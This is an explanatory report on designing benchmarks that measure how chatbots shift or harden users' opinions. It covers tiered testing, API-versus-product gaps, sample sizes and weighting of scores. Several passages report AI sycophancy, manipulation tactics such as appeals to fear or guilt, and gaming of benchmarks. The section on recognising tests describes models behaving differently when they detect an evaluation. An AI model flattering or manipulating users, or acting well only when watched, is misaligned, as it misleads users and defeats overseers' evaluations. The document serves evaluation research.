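Dale and colleagues plan a similar trigger for DeliberationBench, which compares chatbots' influence with that of deliberative polls. They would test each new release on simulated users and recruit human participants only if the results were unusual. Because simulated users still predict changes of opinion poorly, the automated tier proposed here scores only what the model writes.

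A trigger that depends on the norm also misses flattery if every model flatters its users equally, because none of them stands out. A fixed limit avoids this. For example, a rule could flag any model whose confidence moves less than half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

Some models that pass the automated tests should get a human trial too. Suppose companies release 20 models in a year and four of them harden users' views. The automated tests flag three of the four, plus two harmless ones. If only flagged models get human trials, nobody will find the fourth. Picking three of the 15 unflagged models at random gives a 20% chance of finding it, and over five such years the chance of catching at least one missed model is 67%. These extra trials would also show how much the automated tests can be trusted.

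Of the tiers, only the field studies can measure how often persuasive content reaches users. Velez and colleagues, who ran the eight-week experiment on basic income, recommend that evaluations measure this as well as how persuasive the content is. They also think outside auditors could catch a company slanting its chatbot if they regularly sent it the same prompts and checked whether its answers became more politicised. The automated tier could do this at little extra cost.

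### Should researchers test the bare model or the product?

Most benchmarks test a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests directly to the model. Most people instead use a chat product, which may add hidden instructions, memory, search and filters.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chatbot interface. They turned off memory, opened a fresh chat for every question and submitted matching requests within seconds of each other. Across nine benchmarks, the API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The rankings also changed, and the correlation between the API and chatbot rankings averaged only 0.52. It was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from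 about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on one where every system scored between 92% and 96%.

The most relevant result for lock-in comes from a test of sycophancy. The model reads a post from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and separately reads a version with the moral roles reversed. If it sides with both writers, it is flattering at least one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28 percentage points more often in the chat product than through the API, and the fast setting of Gemini 3 Flash did it 19 points more often. Testing only the API would have made both products seem much less sycophantic than they were.

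No simple correction seems to work. When Wang and colleagues added approximate copies of the companies' hidden instructions to the API requests, the typical gap in accuracy shrank only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The direction of the difference can also vary between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to signs of delusion, found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product, but ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the product.

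Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that each product ran exactly the same model as the matching API, so different models may explain part of the gap. This makes the cause harder to identify, but users get the product's answers either way.

A benchmark should probably test both the API and the chat product, and label which one each result came from. The API is practical for thousands of automated questions, and its results apply to firms and governments that build their own services on a model. A smaller sample of the same questions should go through the chat product, followed by the full set if the two sets of results differ widely. The human trials and field studies should use the chat product. Companies would have to cooperate, since their terms of service may forbid automated use of the chat page.

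### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison holds everything constant except the model. In practice, each choice can make some models look better or worse than others.

| Condition | Proposed rule | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Use a dated version and record any update | The result mixes two models |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Use the product's default, then repeat with one neutral prompt for all | A prompt may bring out more influence in one company's models |
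| Memory | Start with empty accounts, then repeat with the same invented history in each | With memory off, a product that uses it to influence people looks harmless |
| Search tools | Test with search on and off | A product that relies on search for its facts looks worse without it |
| Conversation length | Fix the number of user messages and record the word count | Wordy models fit in more argument |
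| Topics | Use the same topics for all, with both sides equally represented | A model may argue one side better |
| Participants | Randomly assign people from one pool to the models, in several countries | Differences between people look like differences between models |
| Control arm | Let a control group discuss travel with the same model | Effects measured against different controls aren't comparable |
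| Follow-up | Survey everyone at the same intervals | A model tested sooner looks more influential |

The system prompt can reverse a ranking by itself. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, told seven models to change people's minds about the minimum wage or college fees for immigrants. Some models got a plain instruction to persuade, and others got one that told them to persuade with information. In the second experiment, the models raised the share of people on their side by these amounts, in percentage points compared with a control group:

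| | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the other instruction. The standard errors range from about two to five points, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. But GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7. If a company could choose the prompt, it could pick the one that made its own model look harmless.

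The gap between the models also varied with the side they argued. Claude scored 26.2 points and GPT-5 scored 20.9 when they argued for the two policies, but their scores were nearly equal (11.8 and 11.9) when they argued against them. Each model argued against the participant's existing view, so the two sides also had different audiences.

DeliberationBench offers a good example of a neutral prompt. Hewitt and colleagues gave the chatbots only one instruction, not to reveal their name or company, so that people's feelings about a brand wouldn't affect the result.

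*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the clearest evidence on participants and control groups. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. Results from India differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a ranking from one country may not hold in another.

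Their control group read cards that favoured one side, which is a much tougher comparison than a chat about travel. On food supplements, a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference. The same model might have looked quite influential if the control group had chatted about travel instead.

Memory is the hardest condition to standardise, because a year of someone's conversations with an assistant can't be recreated in a laboratory. *Tailored to you* compared a model that had no personal information with two substitutes, one based on the participant's earlier conversations and the other on a survey they had filled in. Velez and colleagues asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences written by their usual assistant. This is more realistic than an invented history, but it gives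 every participant a slightly different chatbot.

### How many people does it take?

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose two groups have *n* people each, and express the difference between their average answers, *d*, in standard deviations. The standard error of this difference is √(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*). Solving for *n* gives

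*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people in each group.

| Effect to detect | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One open conversation about basic income | About 120 |
| 0.144 SD | The same effect a month later, if 40% remains | About 760 |
| 0.05 SD | A small difference between two models | About 6,300 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | About 13,600 |

Showing which of two chatbots influences people more takes far more participants than showing that both do. If one shifts opinion by 0.36 SD and the other by 0.31, a trial with 200 people per group would probably detect both effects, but detecting the difference between them takes about 6,300 people per chatbot. If 40% of each effect remains after a month, the difference shrinks to 0.02 SD and the number needed per chatbot rises to about 39,000. Comparing six models means comparing 15 pairs, and a strict correction for that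 many tests raises the required sample sizes by about 80%. If a third of participants drop out before the follow-up, researchers also have to recruit one and a half times as many people.

Surveying people beforehand greatly reduces these numbers. Velez and colleagues compared 1,154 people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction with 1,412 whose chatbot didn't, and their estimate had a standard error of 0.018 SD. Without the earlier surveys and other background information, the standard error would have been about 0.040 SD, and they would have needed nearly five times as many people to reduce it to 0.018 SD. Even with this information, their experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more.

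These numbers are the main reason for having tiers. A few hundred people per model are enough to detect a large immediate effect, but nobody could afford to recruit tens of thousands for every release.

### Why did six chatbots look the same?

Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models changed people's views. The models did differ on one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets (p = 0.01). But with 12 tests, there is about an 11% chance of at least one result that strong by luck.

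The models may have had similar effects, as Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but the experiment was too small to rule out sizeable differences. About three-quarters of the 4,088 participants discussed a policy topic, which leaves roughly 43 people for each model on each topic. The smallest difference that two groups of 43 can reliably detect is 0.6 SD by the formula above, far more than the whole effect of the open conversation about basic income. The actual test was probably more sensitive, since it used people's earlier answers and several proposals at once. Pooling the topics gives about 511 people per model and lowers the detectable difference to 0.18 SD, provided the models differ in the same direction on every topic.

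The DeliberationBench models were not instructed to persuade, which may also matter. When Chen and colleagues told models to persuade, they found a fairly stable ranking, with Claude models usually at the top and Grok usually at the bottom. Models may differ in how well they can persuade and still have much the same influence in ordinary conversation. A benchmark should measure both persuasive ability, which matters more for deliberate lock-in, and ordinary behaviour, which matters more for accidental lock-in.

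Researchers who want to show that two models are equivalent should decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, say 0.05 SD. They can then claim equivalence if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. This takes even more participants than detecting a difference of 0.05 SD, so the result for most pairs of models will be "not yet known".

Asking participants to rate the chatbots wouldn't be enough to compare the chatbots' effects. In the same experiment, people rated DeepSeek's model highly for accuracy and enjoyment and rated GPT-5 below the others on most questions, but the two models had similar effects on people's views.

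### A profile instead of a single score

Suppose a benchmark gives two invented models the following risk scores from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. Each score has a margin of error of 8 points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users respond less to evidence | 60 | 30 |
| Unsupported beliefs persist | 40 | 30 |
| Users' ideas become more alike | 20 | 60 |
| Organisations can't work without it | 30 | 50 |
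| Average with equal weights | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| Average with weights of 40%, 30%, 15% and 15% | 43.5 | 37.5 |

With equal weights, A looks safer. Someone who cares most about individual users' beliefs might choose the other set of weights, and then B looks safer. Neither choice is a mistake, and we can't determine by experiment which weights to use.

Both rankings are also statistically uncertain. The averages differ by 5 points with equal weights and 6 with the others, but if the errors are independent, the margins of error on those differences are about 5.7 and 6.1 points. The averages also hide clear differences in three of the four rows, where the gaps are 30, 40 and 20 points and the margin of error is 11.3.

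Real leaderboards have the same problem. *BenchScope* (2026) randomly varied the weights of six benchmarks in a ranking of 4,576 models. With moderate changes, a different model came first 19% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, reports that 65% of its 304 models moved markedly in rank when the weights changed. Some movement is inevitable, as *ReLE* concedes, but ranks would change little if the separate scores measured much the same thing.

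Results from Google DeepMind also support keeping the rows apart. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to manipulate people about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. When they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, the figure was 8.8%. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Averaging the tactics with their effects would hide this mismatch.

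Buyers and regulators will still want a simple answer, so a benchmark could set a limit for each row and flag any model that exceeds one. Choosing limits requires value judgements, just as choosing weights does, but limits prevent a good result on one row from cancelling out a bad result on another.

Close results should count as ties. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models using only items that gave little special advantage to particular model families. On four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the model pairs that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places.

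### Leaked questions and training to the score

Developers who collect training data from the web can train on public questions like Stacity's without meaning to. Publishing only some of the items makes this easier to detect. If a model gives worrying answers to 5% of the public items but 20% of similar secret ones, it has probably learned the public ones. The secret items become less secret with use, though, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to its servers. The organisers should therefore replace some of them after every round.

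Developers can also train for a good score without seeing any questions. If the benchmark penalises agreement, the easiest way to score well is to train a chatbot that contradicts everyone. Hewitt and colleagues say that DeliberationBench is not a target for training, but that won't stop a company that wants a better score. Each measure should therefore be paired with another that exposes this kind of shortcut. The test of agreement should be paired with a test of accuracy, and the test with strong evidence with one that uses weak arguments. The human trials also offer some protection, because clever phrasing won't improve the result if users still stop responding to evidence.

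### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well only when it identifies a session as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the three large companies' models, the newest always did best.

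This shows what models can recognise when asked, not what they notice unprompted or how they act on it. But recognition can change behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation, including whether it was being tested, led to more covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested led to less.

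Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score next to the results of every safety test. This score needs care because which models seem best at spotting tests can depend on which real conversations the tests are compared with.

A lock-in benchmark could make its tests harder for chatbots to spot by taking its questions from real conversations, with the users' permission. Human trials can also reveal to a chatbot that it is being tested. DeliberationBench, for example, gave participants an editable opening message which stated that they were taking part in a survey about their opinions. Letting people begin in their own words would be better. The field studies provide the final check. If a chatbot flatters users in 5% of test conversations but in 15% of similar real ones, the benchmark should report the 15% figure.

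### How can the topics change without breaking the comparison?

Political topics go out of date, but if a benchmark replaces them, a score from 2027 can't be compared directly with one from 2029. One solution is to keep some topics in both rounds and compare models on those alone. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks instead of models, took a similar approach when it grew from 158 benchmarks to 185, recomputing both rankings using only the benchmarks in both versions.

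A lock-in benchmark also has to allow for changes in people, who may become warier of chatbots over time. Each human trial could therefore include the same reference model, which should have downloadable weights so that nobody can withdraw or update it.

Suppose the reference model shifts opinion by 0.20 SD in 2027 and 0.15 SD in 2029. Model A shifts it by 0.30 SD in 2027, and model B shifts it by 0.24 SD in 2029. A's raw effect is larger, but B has 1.6 times the reference model's effect in the same year and A has 1.5 times. If the organisers subtract the reference effect instead of dividing by it, A leads by 0.10 SD to 0.09 SD. They should choose the method before they see the data and treat a gap this small as a tie.

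### Who gets to define harmful influence?

A few institutions already have most of the influence over how people test AI. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) scored the authority of a large set of public benchmarks by their academic citations and GitHub stars, then divided each score among the institutions that had worked on the benchmark. The top institution held about 31% of all authority, and the top three held nearly half. Models were less concentrated, and the most prolific developer made about 17% of them. The US, China and Britain together produced 83% of the benchmarks.

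The exact degree of concentration is uncertain. The paper gives a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for authority, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one institution has all the authority, but its robustness check starts from 0.675. The researchers also used a language model to infer where each author worked.

A shared benchmark makes results comparable, but it could also increase lock-in. If every developer trained its models to satisfy one group's idea of harmful influence, the models would grow more alike and share that group's mistakes.

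Cebrian and colleagues tested possible remedies in a simulation where evaluators usually choose a popular benchmark but occasionally create a new one. Making evaluators more reluctant to reuse worn-out benchmarks had little effect on concentration, but a small supply of new benchmarks reduced it sharply. That supply works out to about one new benchmark per 10,000-step run, which seems too low to take literally, but the comparison between the two remedies is still useful.

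It suggests that several groups should build lock-in tests, preferably in countries with different political traditions. The groups could share the fixed conditions, the reference model and the reporting format, while each chooses its own topics, counter-evidence and limits. A model that did badly on all the tests would be a much clearer concern than one that did badly on only one. Each test could also have an expiry date, after which outsiders would have to review its definition of harm before anyone used the test again.
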